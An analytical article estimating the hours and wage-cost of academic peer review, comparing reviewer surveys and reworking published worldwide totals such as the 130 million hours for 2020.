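# How long expert peer review takes and what it costs in total

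## What counts as a review and how its hours are measured

In peer review, researchers judge papers and proposals by others in their field. Journals and conferences use it to choose what to publish, and funders use it to choose what to fund. Most reviewers get no fee, though their employers probably pay for much of the time, and no one keeps a central record of the hours. Published figures for a single review range from two to nine hours, partly because reviews differ and partly because the people measuring the time include different things.

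These figures are now also useful for estimating the expert time needed to review AI-generated research. AI systems produce research in large quantities, and Moreno (2026), a journal editor, warned in *Peer Review at Capacity* that generative tools may add submissions without adding expert attention. Expert ratings of AI-generated research take hours like any other review, whether they are used for quality control or as a training signal (feedback from which a system learns).

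### From submission to decision

After authors submit a manuscript to a journal, an editor looks at it and may reject it without consulting anyone, usually because it is outside the journal's scope or plainly falls short of its standards. This is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor invites reviewers, many of whom decline. According to Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), which draws on records from software that thousands of journals use, editors sent 2.4 invitations for each finished review in 2017, up from 1.9 in 2013. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals*, a guide for early-career scientists, cites an analysis of 19 journals that invited about 180,000 researchers to review, of whom more than 113,000 did not accept.

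Two or three reviewers usually read a manuscript, and each sends the editor comments and a recommendation to accept, revise or reject it. The editor weighs the reports and decides. *Peer Review* (Ware, 2008), a survey of 3,040 academics, reported that editors accepted about half of submissions and made four in five of those acceptances subject to revision. After the authors revise the paper and send it back, one or more of the reviewers may read it again. This is called a re-review, and some papers go through several.

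Researchers often send a rejected paper to another journal. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated from survey data that a paper goes to two journals on average before one accepts it. The first journal's reports are often lost when the paper moves, as Moreno complains, and new reviewers repeat part of the work.

### One reviewer, one round

One review usually means one reviewer's work on one manuscript in one round. A paper with two reviewers has had two reviews, or three if one of them later checks the revision.

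There is less agreement on which tasks count toward a review's hours. In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) told the researchers they surveyed to include reading the manuscript, making notes, writing and proofreading the report, and filling in the journal's forms. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) has a broader list, which includes time to understand unfamiliar work, check claims, inspect artifacts such as code or data, and resolve discrepancies. The hours can also depend heavily on what reviewers are asked to judge. In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, a trial of a new review format, reviewers who judged both the quality and the impact of a paper reported spending 3.5 hours on average, while those who judged only its impact reported 1.7.

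Even with the unit fixed, hours per review, per submission and per published article differ. Suppose each first-round review of an invented paper takes four hours and each re-review takes two, the medians that LeBlanc and colleagues found. Journal A rejects the paper after review, and the authors then send it to journal B, which asks for a revision and accepts it.

| Step | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
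| Journal A, first round | 2 | 8 |
| Journal B, first round | 2 | 8 |
| Journal B, re-review by one reviewer | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 18 |

Eighteen hours of reviewing averages 3.6 hours for each of the five reviews and 9 hours for each of the two submissions. The one published article took all 18 hours, but Journal B, counting only the reviews in its own files, would put it at 10. Now suppose the authors had first submitted the paper to a third journal, whose editor desk-rejected it. The average per submission would drop to 6 hours, even though the reviewers still spent 18 hours in total.

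Aczel and colleagues did a similar calculation for journals in general. They assumed that of every 100 submissions, editors desk-reject 45, reject 25 after review and accept 30. They allowed two reviews for each paper rejected after review and three for each accepted paper, for a total of 140. That is 1.4 reviews per submission, about 2.5 per submission that reaches reviewers, and 4.7 per published article. If each review takes six hours, reviewing takes about 8 hours per submission and 28 per published article.

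None of these inputs is firm. The allowance of two reviews for a paper rejected after review and three for an accepted one comes from Publons, whose staff based it on general knowledge of the industry, not specific data. Aczel and colleagues call their own split of the 100 submissions "speculative". Ware's editors had reported fewer rejections, with 20 papers rejected at the desk, 30 rejected after review and 50 accepted. With Ware's split, reviews per submission rise by half, to 2.1, while reviews per article fall only slightly, to 4.2, so the figure per article is less sensitive to errors in the split.

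The number of reviews per paper at a conference also depends on which papers are counted. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, recorded 76,139 reviews of 19,525 valid submissions, but only 13,763 papers received a decision after withdrawals and desk rejections. That is 3.9 reviews per submission. Dividing by decisions instead raises the figure to 5.5, because the total still includes reviews of papers that were withdrawn.

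### How anyone knows the hours

Nearly all the evidence on time per review comes from asking reviewers about their latest review, a typical one or a whole year's work. In *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers’ recommendations*, Barnett, Allen and colleagues (2024) surveyed reviewers at three journals just after they had submitted a report. The median across 398 responses was 3 hours, with the middle half between 2 and 6, compared with a median of 5 hours in an earlier international survey. Fresher memory may explain part of the gap, and so may the kinds of papers reviewed. About a fifth were study protocols, which may be simpler to review, and at least 15% were revised versions.

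Journals' own software logs review time only in days. Publons found a median of 16.4 days between a reviewer's agreement and the finished report, but reviewers spend very little of that time working. The reviewers Ware surveyed said their last review had taken about 24 days, and reported a median of 5 hours spent on a review.

A tool that records activity comes closer to the true hours but can still miscount them. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors wrote a climate report in a tool that recorded their logged-in time, with a 15-minute timeout. The count could still include idle minutes and miss proofreading done outside the tool. A platform that timed reviewers would have the same problems.

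Still, timing reviewers can reveal errors in their own estimates. *ReviewFlow* (2024) describes a timed experiment with software that gives reviewers guiding questions as they read. Participants spent significantly longer on reading and sense-making with the software, and the reduction in their writing time was not statistically significant. Yet 68.8% of them reported that it had saved them time on writing.

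When there is no survey or log, authors assume a number of hours per review. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, use a "working figure" of two hours for a conference review done properly, or six hours for a submission with three reviewers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) uses three hours per review. Submissions to ICLR 2027 had received 125,048 reviews by early November 2026, which would take about 375,000 hours at three hours each, or a third less, about 250,000, at two.

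### Means, medians and memory

Ware's reviewers reported a median of 5 hours per review and a mean of 9. The mean is higher because some reviews take days, which raises the mean but not the median. For example, five reviews of 3, 4, 5, 8 and 25 hours would have a median of 5 and a mean of 9.

The median is the right figure for someone deciding whether to accept an invitation to review, but a total has to be calculated from the mean. The five reviews took 45 hours in total, whereas five times their median is only 25. LeBlanc and colleagues used medians because their data were skewed, then multiplied them to estimate a worldwide cost. If the reported hours are right, that estimate is too low.

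A few very long answers account for much of the mean, and it is hard to know whether they are accurate. People who exaggerate will be overrepresented among those giving long answers, even if people who really do work long hours report them as accurately as anyone else. Surveys also average over people, while calculating a total requires an average over reviews. In Ware's survey, the busiest 44% of reviewers did 79% of the reviews and spent considerably less time on each. If they took 4 hours per review and everyone else took 10 (again, invented figures), the mean over people would be 7.4 hours and the mean over reviews 5.3.

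Labour statisticians have long disagreed about how much people overestimate their working hours from memory. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared the hours people said they worked with time diaries, in which respondents account for all 24 hours of a day. The recalled hours were 5–10% higher. Robinson and colleagues point out that the question is hard to answer because a respondent has only seconds to decide what counts as work, remember every stretch of it and add the stretches up. The gap was much larger for housework in one American study they cite, where men estimated 23 hours a week but their diaries showed 10. Reviewers fit the work in between other duties and without a timesheet, so their overestimates may be closer to those for housework than to those for an office job, though this is a guess.

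Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, reanalyzed the same American data and found the main table of the 2011 article so inconsistent that one column implied a negative share of men. In their reanalysis, respondents overstated their "usual" week by 2.0 to 3.7 hours, depending on the survey. But when respondents were asked how many hours they had actually worked the week before, their average answer was within 0.2 hours of the diaries. Interviewers had first asked about time off and overtime, which may have made those answers more accurate.

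If this carries over to reviewing, a survey should ask about the latest review rather than a typical one. Asking about a typical review can also cause an error in the other direction. Frazis and Stewart note that even an accurate "usual" figure can be a poor guide to the mean, because it tends to be the most common value. With hours as skewed as Ware's, the most common value would be well below the mean, so a total based on it would be too low.

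The size of either error is unknown for reviewers. Aczel and colleagues looked for an objective measure of reviewing time, but the closest they found was the average length of a report, about 390 words. They chose an estimate of 6 hours per review, partly because people tend to overestimate how much they work.

### From hours to a total and a price

Almost every estimate of the cost of peer review uses the same two multiplications:

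total hours = number of reviews × hours per review

value = total hours × hourly wage

If re-reviews take less time than first reviews, the first line becomes the sum of two products, one for each kind of review, as in the table above. The value is a wage-cost, meaning the reviewer's time valued at their ordinary pay, whether or not anyone pays for the review. LeBlanc and colleagues divided a median salary of $90,000 by 1,950 working hours a year to get about $46 an hour. At that rate, the 18 hours spent reviewing the invented paper are worth about $830.

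Estimates of reviewers' hourly pay depend on the number of working hours assumed in a year. For the United States, Aczel and colleagues averaged the annual pay of a postdoctoral researcher and a full professor and divided by 1,767 hours, which gave $69.25 an hour. Dividing by 2,000 hours would have given $61. They used 1,367 hours for Britain and 2,174 for China, so part of the difference between their hourly wages for the two countries comes from the difference in working hours.

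A year of full-time work is commonly taken to be 2,000 hours, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this figure as the base for injury rates, and Arbuzov and colleagues and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* use it for conferences. At 2,000 hours a year, the 375,000 hours for ICLR 2027 come to 188 working years. Aczel and colleagues instead express their worldwide total in years of 24 hours of labour a day for 365 days, or 8,760 hours. Each of these years equals nearly 4.4 working years, so their total can't be compared directly with the conference figures.

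Reviewers' hours are only part of the total time and money that peer review takes. Aczel and colleagues did not count editors' work or the extra invitations editors send when people decline. Authors spend time on the process too. In an earlier survey, LeBlanc and colleagues put the median time to format one manuscript for a journal at 14 hours, more than journal B's reviewers spent on the invented paper.

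## Journal reviewers' own reports of their hours

In surveys since 2007, journal reviewers have reported spending a median of 3 to 6 hours per review and a mean of 6 to about 8.5. Part of the gap between the published figures of 4 and 8.5 hours exists because the first is a median and the second a mean. The surveys also covered different reviews and different kinds of reviewers.

### Three widely cited figures

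The highest figure comes from Ware's 2007–08 survey for the Publishing Research Consortium, a group of publishers and their associations. The summary report gives a mean of 9 hours per review, which is probably rounded, since Aczel and colleagues cite 8.5 hours from a 2008 survey that appears to be the same one. Reviewers in English-speaking regions reported spending considerably less time per review than those in Asia and the rest of the world.

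Working in a second language may explain part of that difference. It would also fit Publons' later finding that reviewers in emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil wrote reports averaging 250 words, compared with 528 in established economies. If both findings hold, some of the reviewers who write the shortest reports spend the most time on them, so a report's length is a poor guide to the hours spent on it.

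The charity Sense About Science ran the next large survey in 2009. According to Science 2.0's *2009 peer review survey issues preliminary results* (2009), 4,037 published researchers completed it, and 3,597 of them answered the questions for reviewers. The stated margin of error for reviewers, 1.6 percentage points, accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

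The average in that survey was 6 hours, but Times Higher Education's *Peer reviewers satisfied with system* reported that one respondent in 100 claimed to have spent more than 100 hours on their last review. That is at least two and a half weeks of full-time work, and some of them may have counted the time the paper sat on their desk. If the 6 hours is a mean, this 1% of respondents account for at least one of those hours, and the mean without them would be about 5 hours or less.

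Publons gives a median of 5 hours for reviews in 2016 but names no source for this number, although it names one for nearly every chart in its report. Its own survey of 11,838 researchers ran in 2018, and the journal software it drew on records days, not hours. Aczel and colleagues attribute the figure to a 2016 survey, but Publons gives 2016 only as the year of the reviews. Publons may have taken the number from one of the earlier surveys it lists. Its blog post *It’s not the size that matters* also gives a typical time of around five hours, without a source.

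Later authors have checked their own results against the Publons figure, which makes it look better supported than it is. But 5 hours was also the median in Ware's survey, and Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2020) arrived at 5 hours per review from their own data in an economics working paper.

### Surveys that put a price on each review

Puehringer, Rath and Griesebner (2021), in *The political economy of academic publishing*, wanted to know how much public money reaches academic publishers as unpaid work. In two rounds in 2020, they invited all 1,496 social scientists with a doctorate whom they had identified at Austrian universities to take a survey. About 158 people, or 10.6%, gave usable answers, and nearly half of them worked in economics or business administration. Respondents reported a mean of 7.35 hours per review and a median of 6, with answers ranging from 1 to 50 hours. In a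 sample this small, one answer of 50 hours raises the mean by about 0.3 hours.

The survey's price per review is wrong. Puehringer and colleagues estimated that an hour of a social scientist's time costs the university €41 to €62, and they valued one review at €168 to €239. But 7.35 hours at those rates comes to about €304 to €457. Their annual figure per scientist agrees with the higher range, so the mistake seems to affect only the price per review.

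LeBlanc and colleagues did a similar calculation without restricting it to one country or field. They ran a 14-question online survey for five weeks in the summer of 2021, asking about manuscripts reviewed in 2020. They recruited mostly through social media, using snowball sampling, in which the first people contacted pass the survey on to others. Of the 354 people who answered at least one question, 308 gave enough information to calculate a cost.

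These respondents are not representative of the world's reviewers. They came from 33 countries, but 44% were in Canada, which supplies about 2.5% of reviews according to the Publons data that LeBlanc and colleagues cite. The authors' main affiliation is a research group on obesity and physical activity, so their contacts probably included many health researchers, but the form had no question about field that could confirm this.

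Respondents reported a median of 4 hours for a first review (the middle half of answers fell between 3 and 6) and 2 hours for a re-review (between 1 and 2). The survey's main advantage over the others is that it covered the two separately. Its instructions also excluded grant proposals, student theses and internal documents, which some respondents might otherwise have counted as reviewing.

LeBlanc and colleagues put the median wage-cost at $179 for a first review and $72 for a re-review. Multiplying the median hours by the median hourly pay of $46 would give $185 and $92. The figures probably differ because they priced each respondent's hours at that person's own pay before taking the median, and the people who take longest are not always the best paid. Over a year, the medians were $1,015 for first reviews and $256 for re-reviews, which total $1,272 per person after rounding, for about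 30 hours of work.

The cost of a review depends at least as much on the assumed pay as on the hours. At $69.25 an hour, the American rate that Aczel and colleagues calculated, the same four-hour review would cost $277, which is 55% more than $179. Using the Publons median of 5 hours instead of 4 would add only 25%.

### Surveys since 2022

Barnett and colleagues found the lowest median, 3 hours. Of the 398 responses they received between March 2022 and April 2023, 255 came from reviewers for *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, 101 from reviewers for *F1000Research* and 42 from reviewers for *Epidemiology*. Only 12% of the reviewers had less than five years' experience. The figure mainly describes established researchers reviewing health papers, who may well be faster than average.

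In a more recent SciPinion poll, *The Current State of Scientific Peer Review Activity*, 41% of scientists said they typically spend 2–4 hours on a review, 31% said 4–8 hours, 15% said 8–16 and 7% said more than 16. The remaining 6% presumably spend less than two hours or have never reviewed. The poll is undated but quotes a respondent's count of reviews for 2024.

On these figures, the median is just over 4 hours. The mean is harder to estimate because the top range has no upper limit. If answers in the top range average 20 hours, and those in every other range average its midpoint, the mean is a little over 6 hours. SciPinion does not clearly state how many people answered. The respondents were very active reviewers, and 84% had completed a review within the past month.

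*Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* reports an average of 3.5 hours, which is low for a mean, but the pilot used a streamlined format, so the figure is weak evidence of how long ordinary journal reviews take.

Nearly all of these hours were reported before reviewers widely used AI. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* (2026) summarizes a survey of more than 2,000 reviewers, authors and editors, in which 53% of reviewers said they use AI for reviewing tasks. The summary does not include the reviewers' hours. AI could save time on writing, but checking its output takes time, and the older surveys can't show which effect is larger.

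### Why the figures run from 4 to 8.5 hours

| Survey | Reviewers answering | Reviews asked about | Median hours | Mean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ware, 2007–08 | Most of 3,040 academics | Not specified in the summary | 5 | 8.5–9 |
| Sense About Science, 2009 | 3,597 | Last review | – | 6 (reported as "average") |
| Publons, for 2016 | Not stated | Reviews in 2016 | 5 | – |
| Puehringer and colleagues, 2020 | About 158 | Not specified | 6 | 7.35 |
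| LeBlanc and colleagues, 2021 | 308 | First reviews in 2020 | 4 | – |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2022–23 | 398 responses | Review just submitted | 3 | – |
| SciPinion, 2024 or later | Unclear | Typical review | Just over 4 | About 6 (estimated from ranges) |

The choice between mean and median explains most of the range. LeBlanc and colleagues' figure of 4 hours is 4.5 hours below Ware's 8.5, but the medians from the two surveys differ by only one hour. The mean exceeds the median by at least 3.5 hours in Ware's survey and by 1.35 hours in the Austrian survey. Ware's respondents may have included more people who reported very long times.

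Counting re-reviews as separate reviews lowers the average time per review. In LeBlanc and colleagues' survey, the medians for the year were 24 hours on six first reviews and 6 hours on three re-reviews. That is 3.3 hours for each of the nine, compared with 4 hours for a first review alone. When a survey asks only about "a review", respondents have to decide whether to count a re-review separately or add its time to that of the first review. If they add it, a four-hour first review and a two-hour re-review count as one six-hour review.

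The effect of asking about the last review rather than a typical one is less clear. The lowest median comes from the survey whose respondents had the freshest memories, as the research on working hours would predict. But respondents to the 2009 survey also described their last review, and they reported an average of 6 hours. None of these surveys asked the same people both questions, which would be the simplest way to measure the difference.

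Hours probably vary by field too, though none of the published results breaks them down that way. The lowest median comes mostly from medical journals and the highest from social scientists. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* also suggests that many medical reviews are short. Of 203 people who had reviewed reports of such trials, 61% spent more than two hours on a manuscript, and the rest spent two hours or less or gave no answer. But the researchers had found almost 8,000 email addresses for invitations, so these 203 may be unusual.

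In Publons' data, reports tend to be longer in psychology, environmental science and the humanities, where papers contain more discussion, and shorter in mathematics and physics. But a short report on a mathematical proof may take days of checking, so these data can't replace a survey of hours by field.

Hours also vary with the paper and the reviewer's experience. Reviewers have told Publons that they spend less time on very poor and very good papers than on those in between. A SciPinion respondent said that the time depends on how many revisions a manuscript needs and how well written it is. Ware found that frequent reviewers are faster. They are probably also more senior on average, but the summary doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of age or rank.

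Because frequent reviewers work faster, the way a survey finds its respondents affects its estimate. Most of these surveys sampled people, but Barnett and colleagues sampled completed reviews, so people who review often had more chances to be included. Their method is better suited to estimating the time an average review takes, but they covered only three journals. In the surveys with low response rates, people who resent the workload may have been keener to answer, or the busiest reviewers may have been too busy to answer. These two effects would probably push the average in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is stronger.

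### The missing logs

No study appears to have logged the hours of a sample of journal reviewers, but one psychologist has published a personal log. Ngiam (2022), in *My peer review process*, used a time-tracking app for six reviews and averaged about 10 hours per first-round review, more than any of the survey averages.

Besides reading and commenting on a paper, Ngiam compares it with its preregistration (a plan the authors filed before collecting data), tries to reproduce the statistical results from the authors' data and code, and runs software that detects misreported statistics. For some reviews, Ngiam also uses simulations to test whether the paper's models can recover known values. The reports average about 1,000 words, roughly twice the 477-word average Publons found.

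Ngiam suspects that this approach differs substantially from other people's, so the 10 hours don't show that reviewers in general underestimate their time. The figure is a rough guide to how long a review takes when the reviewer checks the data and code as well as the text. A journal could test the accuracy of the surveys by asking a few hundred reviewers to run the same kind of app, then estimate their hours from memory a month later.

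## The 2020 estimate of 130 million hours worldwide

Aczel and colleagues, the usual source for the total hours spent on journal reviews, estimated that reviewers worked 130.8 million hours in 2020. They started with the number of articles published that year, estimated how many reviews it took to publish that many, and multiplied by six hours per review. The number of articles comes from data, but the other inputs are assumptions, some much better supported than others. Plausible alternatives give totals from about 78 million to 185 million hours.

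### From articles to hours

| Step | Calculation | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles published in 2020 | – | 4,701,988 | Count from the Dimensions database |
| Papers rejected after review | 4,701,988 ÷ 55 × 45 | 3,847,081 | Assumed 55% acceptance rate among reviewed papers |
| Reviews of accepted papers | 4,701,988 × 3 | 14,105,964 | Assumed two first reviews and one re-review |
| Reviews of rejected papers | 3,847,081 × 2 | 7,694,162 | Assumed two first reviews |
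| All reviews | Sum of the two rows above | 21,800,126 | – |
| Hours | 21,800,126 × 6 | 130.8 million | A cautious choice from surveys |

The article count is fairly reliable. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) compares counts from Dimensions with those from Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The two counts agree to within 9% for nine of the ten publishers. The exception is Hindawi, whose records moved to Wiley in Crossref after Wiley bought the company. The comparison doesn't cover the many tiny publishers, whose articles a database is more likely to miss.

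Aczel and colleagues call their total "almost certainly an underestimate" because Dimensions is incomplete. It collects articles from about 87,000 journals, while Ulrich's, a directory of periodicals, lists nearly 100,000 refereed journals and conference proceedings. But the calculation probably also counts reviews that never happened. It allows three reviews for each item that Dimensions classes as an article, and some of those items are likely to be editorials, letters and other pieces that no one reviewed. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

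The 55% acceptance rate is much less well supported. It is Publons' estimate of the share of peer-reviewed papers that journals accept. Aczel and colleagues tried to check it against data from ScholarOne, a system that journals use to manage submissions. Journals using it accepted 40% of all submissions in 2005 and 35% in 2011, and Aczel and colleagues assumed that the rate had since fallen to 30%. With 45% of submissions desk-rejected, that comes to about 55% of the papers that reach reviewers. But Aczel and colleagues seem to have chosen 30% partly because it leads to Publons' figure, so the check shows only that the figure is possible.

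The estimate is sensitive to the desk rejection rate. At *PLOS ONE*, one of the journals studied, the rate was only 22–26%. If every journal desk-rejected 24% of submissions and still accepted 30%, the other 46% would be rejected after review, and the total would rise to 171 million hours.

The assumed split of 70 rejections for every 30 acceptances is also hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate that authors submit a manuscript to two journals on average, including the one that accepts it. That estimate implies one rejection per published article, but the split implies 2.3. Manuscripts that are never published could account for the extra rejections, but only if there were many of them.

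### The 15 thousand years and the 85 million hours

The paper's abstract gives the total as "over 15 thousand years", while the calculation in the text gives 14,932 years. Both figures count 24-hour days, so the total in working years is higher, at about 65,400.

The 130 million hours would come to about 28 hours a year per reviewer, which is modest. Publons' staff told Aczel and colleagues that the average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year. At that rate, 21.8 million reviews would take 4.6 million reviewers.

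Aczel and colleagues give a different total in their discussion, where they consider what would happen if journals passed on their reviews when a rejected paper moved elsewhere. They write that saving one review per published article would save 28 million hours a year out of "our 85 M hour total estimate", but their total is 130.8 million. The 85 million equals 4.7 million articles times three reviews times six hours, so it leaves out every review of a rejected paper. It may be left over from an earlier draft. The saving of 28 million hours is still correct under their assumptions, but it is 22% of the total rather than a third.

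### Other assumptions and the hours per published article

Each published article accounts for 28 hours of reviewing. The three reviews at the journal that accepts it take 18 of those hours, and the other 10 are its share of the time spent reviewing papers that journals reject.

| Assumption | Total (million hours) | Hours per published article |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours for every review | 131 | 28 |
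| 5 hours for every review | 109 | 23 |
| 8.5 hours for every review | 185 | 39 |
| 6 hours for a first review, 3 for a re-review | 117 | 25 |
| 4 hours for a first review, 2 for a re-review | 78 | 17 |
| 6 hours for every review, 24% desk-rejected and 30% accepted | 171 | 36 |

Aczel and colleagues allow six hours for a second round of review, though they note that it probably takes less time than the first. Halving only the re-review time lowers the total by 11%. Using the medians that LeBlanc and colleagues found, four hours for a first review and two for a re-review, lowers it by 41%.

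The estimate of 78 million hours is probably too low because it is based on medians. The estimate of 185 million, based on the mean from Ware's survey, is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate their hours and the busiest reviewers are faster than average. Six hours per review gives a sensible total between the two, though five or seven hours would also be consistent with the evidence.

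### Pricing the hours

Aczel and colleagues estimated the cost of reviewers' time for only three countries. They had no data on where journal reviewers work or how much they earn, so they assumed that each country's share of the world's reviews equals its share of the world's articles, and that half of reviewers are postdocs and half full professors.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
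| Share of articles | 16.68% | 14.41% | 5.22% |
| Reviews (million) | 3.64 | 3.14 | 1.14 |
| Hours (million) | 21.8 | 18.9 | 6.8 |
| Hourly wage | $69.25 | $33.26 | $57.21 |
| Value (million) | $1,511 | $627 | $391 |

The wages are given to two decimal places, but they are uncertain. The American and British salaries come from a 2018 report by INOMICS, a careers site for economists, who probably earn more than most academics. For China, Aczel and colleagues list a postdoc's salary as $68,174, compared with $65,000 for an American postdoc, and they acknowledge that the Chinese salaries may be inaccurate. Halving those salaries would halve the estimated total for China.

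The total also depends on the assumption that postdocs and professors each do half the reviews. At the salaries Aczel and colleagues use, an American professor's hour is worth about $102 and a postdoc's about $37. They point out that editors disproportionately ask senior researchers to review. If professors did three-quarters of the reviews, the average American wage would be about $85 an hour and the American total would be nearly $1.9 billion.

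The assumption about countries probably understates the American share. LeBlanc and colleagues cite Publons data in which the United States supplied 23% of reviews, and China and Britain 7% each. With those shares and the same wages, the American total rises to $2.1 billion and the Chinese total falls to about $300 million. But these shares are old, and China's share of publishing has grown quickly. According to Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025), authors at Chinese institutions published just over 30% of the articles handled by ScholarOne in 2024.

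The three values add up to $2.5 billion, but they cover only 36% of the estimated reviews. Later papers often omit this detail. *PEDAL* (2026), a paper on sharing AI prompts, gives the cost of peer review as "$1.5–2.5 billion annually", as if it were a worldwide range, but the lower number is for the United States and the upper one is for three countries combined. *The second half of harness design* (2026), a paper on AI agents, correctly limits the $1.5 billion to American reviewers but puts it next to the worldwide hours. A reader who divides the dollars by the hours will get an hourly wage of $15 or less.

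The same inputs give a rough worldwide cost of $5.3 billion to $7 billion. Reviewers outside the three countries worked about 83 million of the 131 million hours. The total is $5.3 billion if they earned the Chinese wage on average, and $7 billion if they earned the average for the three countries, about $53 an hour. Many of them work in Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, where pay is high, but many others work in much poorer countries, so a figure near the lower end seems more likely.

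### Why LeBlanc and colleagues' totals run from $1.1 to $6 billion

LeBlanc and colleagues give three estimates of the total worldwide cost of peer review in 2020. The lowest, $1.1 billion, covers the 2.5 million documents classed as articles in Scopus, a database of about 20,000 journals. They assumed that each article received two first reviews at $179 each and one re-review at $72, for a total of $430.

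The $1.7 billion estimate also includes review articles, book chapters, books and a few other kinds of document, for a total of 2.8 million documents, and assumes three first reviews for each. The extra reviewer accounts for most of the increase. The survey asked only about manuscripts submitted to journals, so its results may not apply to the books in this total.

The highest total, $6 billion, uses the 21.8 million reviews that Aczel and colleagues calculated, at six hours each and $46.20 an hour. The route from the lowest total to the highest is easier to follow one change at a time:

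| Change | Worldwide total |
|---|---|
| Scopus articles only, at $430 each | $1.08 billion |
| Use the 4.7 million articles in Dimensions | $2.02 billion |
| Add two reviews for each paper rejected after review | $3.40 billion |
| Price every hour at $46.20 | $3.59 billion |
| Use 6 hours for every review instead of 4 and 2 | $6.04 billion |

Wider coverage multiplies the total by nearly 1.9, and adding rejected papers and changing the hours each multiply it by about 1.7. LeBlanc and colleagues attribute the larger result to the database and the rejected papers. They don't mention the change in hours, although it adds almost $2.5 billion and means their highest total isn't based on the time their own respondents reported.

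*Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025) cites the survey for both its four-hour estimate and its $6 billion total, as if the total were calculated from that estimate. But four hours for a first review and two for a re-review give $3.6 billion.

The $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion totals are the least useful because they leave out reviews of rejected papers and miss many journals. The choice between $3.6 billion and $6 billion depends mainly on whether to multiply by a median or something closer to a mean. The $6 billion total is better on that point. It also falls within the $5.3–7 billion range derived above from national wages, but this is only weak support because both calculations use the same 130.8 million hours. The $46.20 figure comes from a sample that was 44% Canadian, so it may be too high for the world as a whole.

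### The same formula with 2025 articles

The latest annual count is from the *OA Dashboard* of STM, a trade association of academic publishers. It lists 4.2 million journal articles, review articles and conference papers in 2025. With that number, the formula gives 19.5 million reviews and 117 million hours.

This is less than the total for 2020, but reviewing almost certainly hasn't declined. According to STM's *Methodology & Notes*, the count comes from Scopus, which covers far fewer journals than Dimensions. A fairer comparison uses Scopus for both years. LeBlanc and colleagues found 3.55 million documents of all kinds in Scopus for 2020. The three kinds that STM counts can't have exceeded that total, so they appear to have grown by at least 18% in five years. The growth could be slightly lower, because LeBlanc and colleagues searched in August 2021, when Scopus may still have been adding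 papers from 2020.

If the number of articles in Dimensions also grew by 18%, reviewers worked about 155 million hours in 2025, or 77,500 working years. If a first review takes four hours and a re-review takes two, the total would be about 92 million hours.

Saqr (2025), in *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints*, counted 10.12 million publications registered with Crossref for 2024. For this broader count, the formula would give more than 280 million hours. But the count wasn't limited to journal articles, so it probably includes many publications that no journal reviewed.

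Submissions have grown much faster than published articles. Dahl (2026), who manages ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* that journals using it received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The publisher Springer Nature reports in *Working in partnership to make research open, trusted and valuable* that its submissions rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million.

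Many of these papers never reach a reviewer. In Dahl's data, editors issued 2.49 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2025, up from 1.69 in 2022. Aczel and colleagues had assumed 1.5. Desk rejections rose by 72% over those three years, which implies acceptances rose by only about 17%. Reviewers' hours have therefore probably grown more slowly than submissions, but Dahl doesn't give the number of papers rejected after review, which is needed to confirm this.

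Editors do spend time on desk rejections, which the formula leaves out along with the time lost on invitations. Silverchair reports that editors now send 4.5 invitations for each review they get. At that rate, the 26 million reviews implied by 155 million hours would require about 90 million unsuccessful invitations. If each one takes the editor and the researcher a combined five minutes, they add 7.5 million hours, or 5% of the total.

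### Who donates the time

Aczel and colleagues call reviewers' time a donation in the title of their paper, and many academics see it that way. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes writing and refereeing as labor "donated by academics" that publishers then sell back to universities. A graduate student interviewed for *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (2026) found it "insane" that an employer pays people to work for another company for free.

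The student's complaint implies that the employer donates the reviewing time. Aczel and colleagues similarly write in their discussion that universities and research institutes probably pay for it. *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* also treats reviewing as part of an academic's normal duties. Most universities seem to expect some reviewing, but Aczel and colleagues know of none with an explicit policy on how many hours it should take.

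In the survey by LeBlanc and colleagues, 87.5% of respondents had never received any compensation for a review, and most of the others had received it only rarely, usually as a discount on publishing fees or access to journals. LeBlanc and colleagues didn't ask whether people reviewed during working hours, which would help settle whether universities or reviewers donate the time. A review written during working hours takes time from research or teaching that the university pays for, while one written on a Sunday probably takes the reviewer's free time. The distinction is blurry for academics without fixed hours, since an afternoon spent reviewing may push other work into the weekend.

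Calling peer review a "donation" also overlooks what reviewers get back. Anyone who publishes in journals relies on other people's reviews, about 4.6 per article by the formula. Researchers who review roughly as much as their own papers require are exchanging work with colleagues, although a publisher that profits from the exchange may still be getting something valuable for free.

### Whether wages are the right price

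Valuing time at wages is common. *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024), for example, estimates the marginal cost of publishing a paper by multiplying the gross annual wage of editors and reviewers by the share of their time spent on the process, then dividing by the number of papers they handle in a year. Gross wages leave out pension contributions, offices and other employment costs, so a university's full cost per hour is higher.

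Wages may also overstate the cost. In Publons' 2018 survey, a third of reviewers said they accept invitations partly to keep up with research in their field. Some of the time they spend reviewing replaces reading they would have done anyway.

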